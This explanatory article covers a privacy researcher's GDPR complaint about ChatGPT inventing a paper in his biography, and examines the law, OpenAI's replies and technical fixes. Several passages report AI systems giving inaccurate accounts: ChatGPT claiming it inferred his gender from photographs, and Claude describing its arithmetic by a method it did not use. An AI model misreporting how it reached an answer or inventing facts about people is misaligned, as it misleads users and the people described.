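# Łukasz Olejnik's GDPR complaint about ChatGPT and Poland's investigation of OpenAI

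## The false biography and the correspondence with OpenAI

In August 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, complained to Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) about OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018. Earlier in 2023 he had asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself, and the reply contained false statements about his work. He asked OpenAI to correct them and to explain what data it held about him and how it used them. OpenAI replied several times over about ten weeks, but in Olejnik's view it neither corrected the statements nor gave the explanation he had asked for. On 20 September UODO confirmed in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it was handling the complaint. The statement summarises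 Olejnik's allegations but does not rule on them.

Olejnik was unusually well prepared to bring the complaint. He holds a doctorate in computer science from the French research institute INRIA and a master's degree in information technology law from Edinburgh, according to *Dr Lukasz Olejnik*, his visiting fellow profile at King's College London. His *Biography* also lists a term on the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the body that sets web standards. He advised the International Committee of the Red Cross on cyberwarfare and worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data. Much of his research concerns what websites can learn about visitors from details that look harmless, such as a laptop's battery level or the pages a person has visited before. Olejnik writes in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that he is neither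 an activist nor an NGO, that he has followed the GDPR since the early 2010s, and that this is his first complaint. His lawyer, Maciej Gawroński of the Warsaw firm GP Partners, took the case without a fee. Gawronski (2023) later told UODO in *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint* that his client cared more about how OpenAI would protect personal data in future than about establishing past violations.

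### The terms of the law

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything an organisation does with it, including collecting, storing and sharing it. A false statement about a named person is also personal data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (the right to rectification), which would never apply if only true statements were personal data.

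Most of the duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Olejnik's complaint identifies OpenAI's US company as the controller. Article 15, the right of access, lets a person ask a controller whether and how it processes their data and request a copy. Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires the controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data, and Article 16 lets a person ask for their data to be corrected. Olejnik invoked his rights to access and correction in his first email.

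### How a language model can invent a publication

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these by training the program to predict the next word in passages from an enormous collection of text (the training data). After each prediction, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right word more probable. To answer a question, the trained model calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words), picks one, adds it to its answer, or output, and repeats the process. It doesn't consult a list of anyone's papers unless the developer has attached a search tool. OpenAI gave Olejnik much the same account in an email quoted in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023). The company wrote that ChatGPT works by "outputting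 the next most likely word", which in some cases "may also not be the most accurate one".

So if a sentence begins by crediting a privacy researcher with a paper, ChatGPT will probably continue it with something that resembles the title of a privacy paper. That could be the real title, but many others fit the sentence just as well.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models would make errors of this sort even if every sentence in their training data were true. The proof starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, with small corrections. Some facts are nearly impossible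 to sort because they follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other facts about them, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think bluffing persists after this second stage because most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. They also report a case much like Olejnik's. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. ChatGPT's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which sounds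 plausible for someone in his field.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes a circuit in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes it refuse to answer by default. A familiar name switches off the refusal. If the model has learned little else about the person, it then makes up an answer. This suggests that the people most exposed to false biographies include specialists whose names appear in many places but whose lists of papers appear in few. Nobody has published a comparable trace of ChatGPT producing Olejnik's biography, so this is only a likely explanation of his case.

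### The paper from 2020

The biography described Olejnik's field accurately enough as web browsing history, online tracking and user privacy. As an example of his work, it cited "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy", a paper he had supposedly co-authored in 2020. Olejnik told OpenAI that both the title and the date were wrong. According to Gawronski, ChatGPT also wrongly attributed several other articles to Olejnik, but the complaint does not list them. It also does not give the wording of Olejnik's prompt or identify which of the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, produced the text. These omissions make the episode hard to reproduce, especially since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

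His best-known work on the subject is real and easy to find. *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* (Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc, 2012) examined whether the set of websites a person has visited could serve as a fingerprint. Browsers at the time displayed visited links differently from unvisited ones, so a web page could test addresses one by one to see which a person had visited. The three researchers ran a public demonstration site that checked visitors' browsers against a list of more than 6,000 popular destinations, and analysed the results for 368,284 people. The detected history was unique for 69% of them, and for 97% of those with at least four detected sites. Testing for 50 well-chosen pages was enough to single out 42% of users. A journal version appeared in 2014 as *On the Uniqueness of Web Browsing History Patterns*.

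The biography was right about the paper's topic and co-authorship, but the year was off by eight and the title was not his. The invented title is also vaguer, suggesting a general survey of what browsing histories reveal, whereas the actual paper measures their uniqueness. The publication list *Lukasz Olejnik* in the CSAuthors database, which covers at least eleven of his papers and may not be complete, contains nothing under the invented title. Its only entry for 2020 is about a browser interface for light sensors.

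Some real publications might have contributed to the false output. The same list includes a 2010 paper, "Web Browser History Detection as a Real-World Privacy Threat", which shares the phrase "Web Browser History" and the word "Privacy" with the invented title. Other researchers did publish a paper on browsing histories in 2020. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the 2012 study at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, with two weeks of data from about 52,000 users, and found that 99% of the distinct profiles were unique. Olejnik (2020), in *Web browsing histories are private personal data*, welcomed the replication and concluded from it that browsing histories can fall under the GDPR, because the law treats the possibility of singling someone out as a sign that data are personal. His name, the subject and the year 2020 therefore appeared together on at least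 one public page. It is unknown whether that page was in ChatGPT's training data or influenced the output.

Olejnik and his lawyer describe the error slightly differently. In the complaint, his lawyer describes a wrong title and date for an article that Olejnik did write, but doesn't identify the article. On his blog, Olejnik refers to fictitious works and rejects the usual word "hallucination" for them. The difference affects how the error should be corrected. If the output garbled a real paper, the title and year should be corrected, which requires knowing which paper was meant. If there was no real paper, the sentence should be deleted.

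### The question about his gender

Olejnik also asked ChatGPT what his gender was, and it correctly replied that he is male. When he asked how it had determined this, the reply described an analysis of available information, including photographs and biographical details from several sources. In the complaint, Gawronski presents this description as evidence of what ChatGPT did.

A chatbot's account of how it reached an answer is weak evidence of how it actually did so, because the model generates the account in the same way as the answer and has no log of its calculations to read from. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is how people explain addition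 in the texts Anthropic trained it on.

Researchers still disagree about how much such explanations are worth. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls their faithfulness questionable and finds it unlikely that they reflect real introspection. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanations made a second model between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting the first model's behavior, so the explanations do carry some information. But some explanations in the same experiments were badly misleading. In one scenario about a car and pedestrians, swapping the pedestrians' genders produced a choice that contradicted the model's stated reasoning. The average gain in accuracy also does little to show whether a single explanation from 2023 is faithful, since nobody can test it.

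A simpler possible explanation is Olejnik's first name. Łukasz is a man's name in Polish, and the model's training text would have repeatedly paired it with "he" and "his". The reference to photographs is also hard to reconcile with the complaint's description of ChatGPT as learning from a huge database of text. The exchange shows that ChatGPT would supply a personal characteristic on request, with a confident account of its source, but not that OpenAI held photographs of Olejnik or compared sources about him. Olejnik is more careful than his lawyer on this point, writing of profiling that "seemingly" detects demographic data by unclear means. Only OpenAI could say what it held, and Olejnik had already asked the company by then.

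### The emails, March to June 2023

The exchange with OpenAI ran as follows.

- 27 March: Olejnik asked for all the information OpenAI had about him, including data from outside his user account and the logic of any automatic processing, and for a correction of the passage about the 2020 paper.
- 18 April: OpenAI, which in an earlier undated message had reported blocking answers to questions containing his name, replied that it could not change the statement, and attached a document responding to his request for access.
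- 19 April: Olejnik specified what was still missing, including the categories of data, the sources from which OpenAI had obtained them and the recipients.
- 6 May: OpenAI answered that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply to ChatGPT, and sent links about its subcontractors and data controls.
- 7 June: OpenAI sent further general information about how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work, where personal data come from and which companies are its affiliates.

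Olejnik received nothing after that.

OpenAI's message of 6 May caused a confusion that runs through the complaint. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A controller that makes such decisions must explain the logic behind them, and Olejnik had asked for that explanation. OpenAI wrote that it "does process any personal data using automated decisions" of this kind, then argued that it does not, since a human user writes every prompt. Someone probably left out the word "not", and OpenAI later amended the sentence to a denial. Gawronski still counts the episode as a contradictory answer. His account of the facts puts the apparent admission before the denial, but his legal argument has OpenAI denying automated processing first and then asserting it. The April document had an entry on automated decisions,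 which might explain the order in the legal argument, but the complaint does not quote that entry.

Everything public about these emails comes from the excerpts and summaries in the complaint. Gawroński sent UODO the full correspondence as an exhibit but quoted from it selectively, as a lawyer for one side would. The quotations are probably accurate, since Gawroński (2023), *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych*, the Polish text of the complaint, reproduces the same passages in the original English. The summaries are less certain, and OpenAI's account is missing. Lomas (2023), in *Poland*, a TechCrunch report written the day after Olejnik filed, asked the company about the complaint but had received no reply by publication.

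## What OpenAI disclosed about his data

OpenAI answered Olejnik's access request mainly in a PDF attached to its email of 18 April. Article 15 entitles a person to confirmation of whether their data is being processed, a copy of that data, and specified information about the processing. The table compares these requirements with OpenAI's response as Gawronski describes it.

| What Article 15 requires | What OpenAI gave Olejnik |
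|---|---|
| Confirmation that the controller processes the person's data | A general acknowledgement that training data include personal data, but no word on whether his were among them |
| Purposes | An entry on purposes |
| Categories of data | An entry on categories that left out training data |
| Recipients, or categories of recipient | Vendors and service providers, affiliates, third parties |
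| Storage period, or how the controller sets it | An entry on retention |
| The person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority | An entry on rights |
| Any available information about the source | One sentence |
| Automated decisions and the logic behind them | An entry on automated decisions |
| Safeguards for transfers outside the EU | An entry on transfers |
| A copy of the data | Instructions for obtaining account details, billing information, IP address, chat history and login data, uploads, support messages and forum activity |

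The headings in OpenAI's response closely match Article 15. Gawronski concedes that the response gives the impression of meeting the article's requirements, but he objects to the content under the headings.

### The missing training data

Everything in the last row of the table comes from a person's use of OpenAI's services. Someone who had never used those services would have received nothing, even if ChatGPT could write a page about that person. Olejnik had an account, but his account details couldn't explain why ChatGPT credited him with a paper he hadn't written. His first email had also asked for "the external data that you used".

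Gawronski's central allegation about access is that OpenAI answered Olejnik as a user but not as a person described in the training data. OpenAI said it did not use training data to identify people or remember information about them, and that it was working to reduce the personal data in its training sets. Gawronski welcomes both practices but argues that the GDPR still covers any remaining personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, takes the same view of the law in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping is the automated copying of web pages, and the EDPB counts extracting, cleaning and storing personal data from them as processing.

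OpenAI never confirmed that its training data included text about Olejnik, but ChatGPT's accurate description of his field makes this very likely. Gawronski instead argues that because ChatGPT's knowledge ended in 2021, OpenAI must have kept a copy of the text ChatGPT learned from. That shows OpenAI stored text, but not that any of it concerned Olejnik. Gawronski also suggests that OpenAI deliberately hid its use of personal data for training. His only evidence is the omission, and OpenAI's acknowledgement that training data contain personal data counts against this claim.

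### Who received the data

Article 15(1)(c) gives people a right to know the "recipients or categories of recipient" of their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). In 2019 a man identified as RW asked Austria's postal company who had received his data. It replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and later listed types of customer, such as mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties. Two Austrian courts held that the word "or" let the company choose how specific to be.

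The CJEU disagreed. It found the wording inconclusive and relied on the purpose of the right. People need to know who holds their data to have it corrected or erased, or to go to court. The controller must therefore name the actual recipients if the person asks. It may give only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

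The Court ruled about ten weeks before Olejnik first wrote to OpenAI. OpenAI still answered with broad categories, although it presumably knew the names of its vendors and affiliates. When Olejnik pressed for details, OpenAI sent a link to its list of sub-processors, and in June it added information about its affiliates.

A processor is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, such as a cloud host. Strictly, a sub-processor is a company that a processor hires, though the complaint uses the word for OpenAI's own suppliers. Article 4(9) of the GDPR defines a recipient as a person or body that receives personal data, "whether a third party or not", so a hosting company that receives Olejnik's data is also a recipient. Gawronski therefore overstates the contrast in calling the list misleading because sub-processors and recipients are different things. The list may have answered part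 of Olejnik's question, but it didn't establish which companies had received data about him or who the "third parties" in the April response were.

Gawronski also argues that ChatGPT's users are recipients, since anyone who asks about Olejnik may receive personal data about him. He wants OpenAI to list them only as a category because he thinks the company could not identify them individually. OpenAI keeps chat histories, so it might be able to find some of the people who asked, but naming them would expose their personal data.

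Whether ChatGPT's users count as recipients of Olejnik's data matters more for corrections than for disclosure, since he would learn little from being told that ChatGPT has users. Article 19 requires a controller that corrects data to inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If users count as recipients, OpenAI might have to notify people who had already read the false biography, even after it fixed the output.

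### Where the data came from

When a controller did not collect data from the person concerned, Article 15(1)(g) requires it to give "any available information" about the source. OpenAI wrote that it obtained data sets "from publicly available sources, such as the Internet", or from third parties it had verified.

The word "available" probably means a controller doesn't have to reconstruct the origin of every sentence. But OpenAI must have had more information than it gave, because it could not have verified its suppliers without knowing who they were. Gawronski asks only for the categories of sources and the names of the third parties. He weakens the point by calling that one sentence OpenAI's entire answer on sources, because his own account of the facts mentions further general information about them in the email of 7 June. He doesn't quote that email, so it is hard to tell how much it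 added.

The EDPB's draft is much more demanding. It calls for AI developers to publish a list of sources as complete as possible, with reasons for any gaps, and recommends a searchable list of domain names and page addresses. Olejnik could have used such a list to look for his own website. The draft appeared three years after his request and concerns public notices, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI had to tell him in 2023.

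### Automated decisions

OpenAI's reason for not applying Article 22, that a human writes every prompt, is weak. The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so human involvement counts only if the person takes part in the decision itself. A bank clerk who types an applicant's name into a scoring program has not reviewed the score. A better argument would have been that a biography is not obviously a decision and that the complaint identifies no legal or similarly serious effect on Olejnik.

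The CJEU has since read Article 22 broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the court held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, Article 22 might apply if an employer relied heavily on ChatGPT's account of a candidate's publications. The complaint does not describe anyone using the biography this way.

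In a second judgment, in February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gave a customer the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An Austrian mobile operator had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company relying on trade secrets must show the protected material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling would help Olejnik only if ChatGPT's output about him counted as an automated decision.

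Olejnik's email also asked for the "logic involved in any automatic personal data processing", a phrase from recital 63 of the GDPR that is not limited to Article 22. Recitals help interpret the law but do not create duties on their own. However, Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation "at least" for Article 22 decisions, which leaves some room for a wider duty. OpenAI met part of this request by describing next-word prediction and, later, how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work, but it did not explain how it had processed data about Olejnik.

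The garbled email of 6 May, which OpenAI later corrected, adds little to the legal case. The complaint also conflates automated processing with automated decisions under Article 22 when it treats the email as a statement about processing "by automated means". That phrase covers any processing by computer, while Article 22 decisions are a much narrower group.

### The claims under Articles 12 and 5(1)(a)

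Article 12 requires controllers to answer requests in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, and to make it easier for people to use their rights. Gawronski calls OpenAI's answers a façade, citing the many links to other pages, the need to send follow-up questions to different addresses, and the list of sub-processors OpenAI sent when asked about recipients. The contradictory email matters more under Article 12, since a confusing answer can breach it even if the company later corrects the answer.

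Gawronski uses the same evidence for his broadest claim, under Article 5(1)(a), which requires lawful, fair and transparent processing. The transparency claim is the best supported, because after ten weeks of emails Olejnik still didn't know whether OpenAI had used text about him for training. Gawronski's fairness argument is that a company unable to explain its processing is handling data in an untrustworthy way, which largely repeats the point about transparency.

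The claim about lawfulness is less developed. Processing needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or the controller's legitimate interests. The complaint mentions that Italy's authority doubted OpenAI had one for training, but does not itself argue this. It bases the claim on how OpenAI handled Olejnik's request.

### The duty to inform people who never asked

Article 14 requires a controller that obtains personal data from sources other than the people concerned to inform them without waiting for a request. According to the Personal Data Protection Office, Olejnik alleges that OpenAI acquired his data in 2021 and never told him. The complaint's final list of breaches omits Article 14, although Olejnik had cited it in his first email. In the November supplement, Gawronski made the duty to inform people about training one of the key issues in the case.

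Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people individually where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In May 2024, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT accepted that it is "usually not practicable or possible" to inform everyone whose data a company scrapes (quoted in Verdict, 2024). The taskforce's views were preliminary and did not bind national investigations, according to Privacy-Web's *Rapport EDPB over het werk van de ChatGPT taskforce* (2024).

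To apply the exception under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, the controller weighs the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. In one example, a developer that collects up to 20 years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, need not contact them individually. In another, a developer that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must write to each of them. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026).

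Olejnik's contact details were easy to find, but the EDPB applies this test to the dataset as a whole, so OpenAI probably did not have to write to him individually. The exception still required OpenAI to make the information public. Gawronski says that the substantive part of OpenAI's August 2023 privacy policy left out training. If he is right, OpenAI may have breached Article 14 even though contacting everyone was impracticable.

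### Finding one person in the training data

The exception in Article 14 does not cover requests under Article 15, but OpenAI has a serious practical defence there too. OpenAI trains its current systems on datasets of "trillions of tokens" (fragments of words), according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. A search for "Łukasz Olejnik" would miss pages that describe him without naming him and might return pages about other people with the same name. To answer such requests reliably, OpenAI might have to build an index of everyone mentioned in its training data, which could intrude on privacy more than the training did.

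Article 11 exists partly to prevent this. If a controller's purposes do not require it to identify people, it need not collect or process extra information just to comply with the GDPR, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20 generally do not apply. The EDPB acknowledges that a developer may struggle to determine whose data a scraped dataset contains. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the acknowledgement but finds that the draft's requirements do not always account for this difficulty.

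Even under this defence, the rights apply again if the person supplies enough information to identify them. Olejnik had given OpenAI his name, his field and the disputed passage, and he could have added the addresses of his website and papers. A search for these would have been incomplete, but it could have found something. Article 12(2) also requires a controller that refuses on this ground to demonstrate that it can't identify the person. Nothing quoted in the complaint shows that OpenAI tried to do this. OpenAI said it had already blocked answers to questions containing his name, although detecting a name in a conversation is far easier than searching a training set. Even without a search, OpenAI could have told him that its training data probably included public pages about him, named its main sources and explained why it could not list every passage.

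### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI has since published much of the general information that Olejnik found missing. By November 2024, OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) directed readers to a help article on training data. The current *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 24 August, itself states that OpenAI trains its models on freely accessible internet content and data from third-party partners, and that it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

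The help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, forums and blogs among OpenAI's sources, along with material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI says it filters out sites that aggregate personal information, but acknowledges that training data "may incidentally include personal information". Models may learn from such information how names and addresses work in language, or how to recognise public figures. OpenAI sets no fixed retention period but promises periodic reviews. *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes a tool that detects and masks personal information before training.

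OpenAI still describes most recipients by category, and it does not name the websites or data partners its training data came from in either the policy or the help article. OpenAI asks people who want to exercise their rights over training data to send their name, relevant web addresses or examples of ChatGPT's output. It could at least use those details to look for some of the text about them, but it does not say in the help article whether it will search the training data.

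## Whether ChatGPT's errors about a person can be corrected

OpenAI told Olejnik on 18 April 2023 that it was "unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged". It offered instead to stop ChatGPT from generating his name, and asked whether he wanted this. In the complaint, however, Gawronski writes that OpenAI imposed a block that Olejnik had never requested. He relies on OpenAI's first message, in which, by his summary, OpenAI treated the request as settled because ChatGPT would no longer answer questions containing Olejnik's name. He does not quote the message.

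Both accounts could be true if OpenAI first blocked questions about Olejnik and then offered to filter his name out of replies to other questions too. Alternatively, the first block may never have taken effect, or OpenAI may have lifted it by April. In either case, OpenAI left the false sentence uncorrected, and its only remedy was to stop ChatGPT from talking about Olejnik.

### Correction, erasure and restriction

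The GDPR gives people separate rights to have their data corrected, erased or restricted. Under Article 16, the controller corrects inaccurate data or completes incomplete data. Under Article 17, it deletes the data, for example because it processed them unlawfully or no longer needs them. Under Article 18, it keeps the data but largely stops using them, for example while it checks a fact that the person disputes.

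Gawronski classifies the block as restriction because OpenAI kept the data and stopped only showing them to ChatGPT's users. Recital 67 partly supports this, since it lists making data unavailable to users as one way to restrict processing. But the block doesn't exactly fit Article 18, which gives the person the choice to restrict processing and lets the controller do little with the data except store them unless the person consents. Nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI stopped using text about Olejnik for training. A name filter may therefore fall short of restriction too, which if anything strengthens Olejnik's case.

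### The argument for correction

Gawronski's argument under Articles 16 and 5(1)(d) has six steps:

1. What ChatGPT writes about Olejnik is his personal data, and OpenAI is the controller.
2. The sentence about the 2020 paper is inaccurate.
3. Article 16 entitles Olejnik to a correction without undue delay, and he asked for one.
4. Article 5(1)(d) requires OpenAI to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, at least once someone reports an error.
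5. OpenAI could have built a way to correct the output, since it can already block content.
6. It corrected nothing, so it breached both provisions.

The first step matters because OpenAI might have had no false text about Olejnik to correct. Gawronski contrasts ChatGPT with a classic search engine, which shows people what its sources contain. ChatGPT can turn accurate sources into a false statement, so he argues that OpenAI must also correct errors that arise when the model generates text. Kalai and colleagues later proved that models make errors even when all their training data are true, which supports his argument.

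Gawronski sensibly limits the fourth step by accepting that the accuracy principle is not absolute. He quotes a legal commentary that says controllers need not search systematically for inaccurate data but should respond to signs of error. Olejnik had given OpenAI such a sign when he sent it the exact sentence and told it what was wrong.

The fifth step is the weakest. Software can detect a name and block a reply without any information about the person, whereas a correction requires the right answer and a way to make ChatGPT use it. Gawronski believes that OpenAI could develop such a mechanism but offers no evidence that one would have worked in 2023. This gap weakens the claim under Article 5(1)(d) more than the one under Article 16, because Article 16 has no exception for technically difficult corrections. Gawronski adds that if OpenAI thought correction was impossible, it should have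 consulted the authorities, for example under Article 36, which covers high-risk processing that a controller cannot make safe by itself.

Gawronski also argues that the problem is systemic. In its privacy policy at the time, OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct inaccuracies "in every case", and Gawronski thinks it highly likely that the company could rarely correct them. He therefore alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) in the body of the complaint, but leaves that article out of the closing list of violations. The omission may not matter much, since UODO has the full argument and the same facts support the Article 16 claim. But if UODO followed the list closely, it could decide on Olejnik's individual right to correction without ruling on the general duty to keep personal data accurate, which also protects people who never complain.

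### Data protection by design and the impact assessment

Article 25(1) requires a controller to build data protection into a system when planning it and while running it. Gawronski argues that OpenAI ignored this duty completely. His evidence is that people could not get errors corrected and that OpenAI left training out of its account of how it used personal data. He also accuses OpenAI of testing ChatGPT with personal data after its release rather than during design.

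He measures ChatGPT against a well-known set of privacy by design principles, such as making privacy the default. These are broader than Article 25, which requires appropriate measures given the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The lack of a correction tool does not by itself prove a breach. UODO would need to know what OpenAI could have built before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and whether it considered doing so.

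The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with three provincial regulators, examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when Olejnik complained. It found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without establishing how accurate its statements about people were. The regulators quote an OpenAI co-founder saying that factuality had been the company's biggest concern before the launch. OpenAI went ahead because limited evaluations suggested the model was somewhat more factual than its rivals. The regulators applied Canadian law, but their evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk before the launch would be just as relevant under Article 25 of the GDPR.

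Gawronski also asks UODO to make OpenAI submit its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks that processing poses to people. Article 35 requires one before processing that is likely to be high-risk. He doesn't allege a breach of Article 35. He wants the DPIA mainly as evidence, along with its version history, which could show whether OpenAI considered false biographies before the launch or only after people complained. In his November supplement, he suggests asking whether the DPIA covered hallucinations and whether OpenAI had analysed correction modules, filters and machine unlearning. As an example of what was possible, he cites a feature of Google's chatbot Bard that checked its answers against Google's search results.

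### Technical remedies

OpenAI could try to fix a false biography at several points between the training data and the user's screen.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks a name or detail before the user sees it | The model and its training data |
| Store of corrections | Replaces reported errors with checked facts | The model, and errors nobody has reported |
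| Web retrieval | Gives the model current web pages to answer from | The model, and any errors on those pages |
| Model editing or fine-tuning | Adjusts parameters to change particular answers | The training data, and possibly the same error in other contexts |
| Machine unlearning | Adjusts parameters to remove the influence of chosen text | Possible traces of that text |
| Retraining | Learns all the parameters again from altered data | The model's tendency to guess |

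OpenAI described its procedure to the Canadian regulators. It first verifies that the information relates to the person making the request, and checks whether the model produces the error. It may then try fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist and filters prompts and replies for them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that blocking might be the only viable alternative when correction fails. They also noted that OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks anything if it can't verify the link to the person.

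Filtering by name alone blocks replies about everyone who shares the name, and suppresses true statements along with false ones. This became obvious in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply when it reached certain names. One was David Mayer, a common name that OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had earlier invented an allegation of sexual harassment. For a researcher like Olejnik, such a filter would hide his real papers along with an invented one. OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block individual details about public figures and leave the rest.

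The complaint proposes a module that would check ChatGPT's output against a database of corrected results. This would catch the invented paper title Olejnik reported, but ChatGPT might make up a different one next time. A list of his actual papers would be more useful than a list of past errors, and a web search can often find such a list.

After a request to correct information about a person, OpenAI can now steer ChatGPT towards searching the web whenever someone asks about them. The Canadian regulators accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to correct output under federal law. They also reported some of OpenAI's test results. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people that models answered without web access, accuracy averaged 41% and ranged from 15.5% to 70%. On a newer test that asks for biographies, GPT-5 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without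 browsing and 1.0% with it.

The two tests differ too much to show how far OpenAI's models have improved, but judging by the GPT-5 figures, browsing seems to remove most of the remaining errors. Those figures come from biographies of notable people, however, and ChatGPT may do worse on people with less written about them. Search also isn't always on, so an old error could return when ChatGPT answers without searching. Browsing should work well for Olejnik because his publications are easy to find online.

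Model editing involves looking for the parameters most responsible for a particular association and altering them. It suits a stable error, such as a wrong birthplace that a model gives every time. The invented paper may not be a stable error. If ChatGPT could have generated many plausible titles, suppressing one would leave the others. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on Olejnik's real publications would probably help more, though the Canadian regulators doubted that OpenAI could guarantee that an error would never recur.

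Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned from a particular text. OpenAI told the regulators that this is not currently feasible. Each training step depends on all the previous ones, so the influence of one text spreads across billions of parameters, and OpenAI has no record of which text changed which parameter. Arentowska (2026), in *Prawo do bycia zapomnianym w erze AI*, a Polish law article on the right to erasure, also concludes that nobody can yet completely remove training data from a model in practice. Complete erasure is a higher standard than correcting one sentence, though. Unlearning might even lead to more errors about Olejnik, because if ChatGPT forgot the pages about his work but still recognised his name, it would be more likely to guess.

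Retraining a model without certain text is the most thorough way to remove that text's influence, but it is far too expensive to do for each complaint. OpenAI says it filters information covered by deletion requests out of future training runs, but this doesn't change existing models. A retrained model might still invent a paper.

The most practical remedy today is probably to combine web retrieval with a narrow filter for the reported error. OpenAI introduced its search-based corrections and detailed filters for models later than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show what it could have done for Olejnik in April 2023. But they weaken any argument that OpenAI can do nothing now.

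### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, the parameters record relationships between fragments of words and hold no retrievable entries about people, so the model contains nothing for a person to correct or erase.

The EDPB took a broader view that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the Irish authority's request. It said personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if someone using reasonably likely means would have an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set or obtaining such data through queries. Authorities must decide case by case whether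 a model is anonymous.

The opinion fits Olejnik's experience fairly well, though it doesn't assess ChatGPT specifically. He asked an ordinary question and got an accurate description of his field, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may learn to recognise public figures. The opinion also says that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from a model. But one correct description of a research field is weak evidence about everything the parameters contain, and UODO would have to examine the model itself to settle the question.

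The disagreement has a limited effect on Olejnik's complaint because he asked for a correction to an output, and the Hamburg authority accepted that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. It matters more for the remedy. If the model contains no personal data, correcting what ChatGPT displays is enough. If it does, an authority might also require changes to the model, though the technical limits would remain.

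The EDPB says output filters and unlearning could help a company justify processing on the basis of its legitimate interests, but it warns against confusing such measures with what the GDPR already requires. OpenAI therefore can't assume that a filter satisfies Article 16 just because the EDPB recommends filters for another purpose.

### Probable text and warnings

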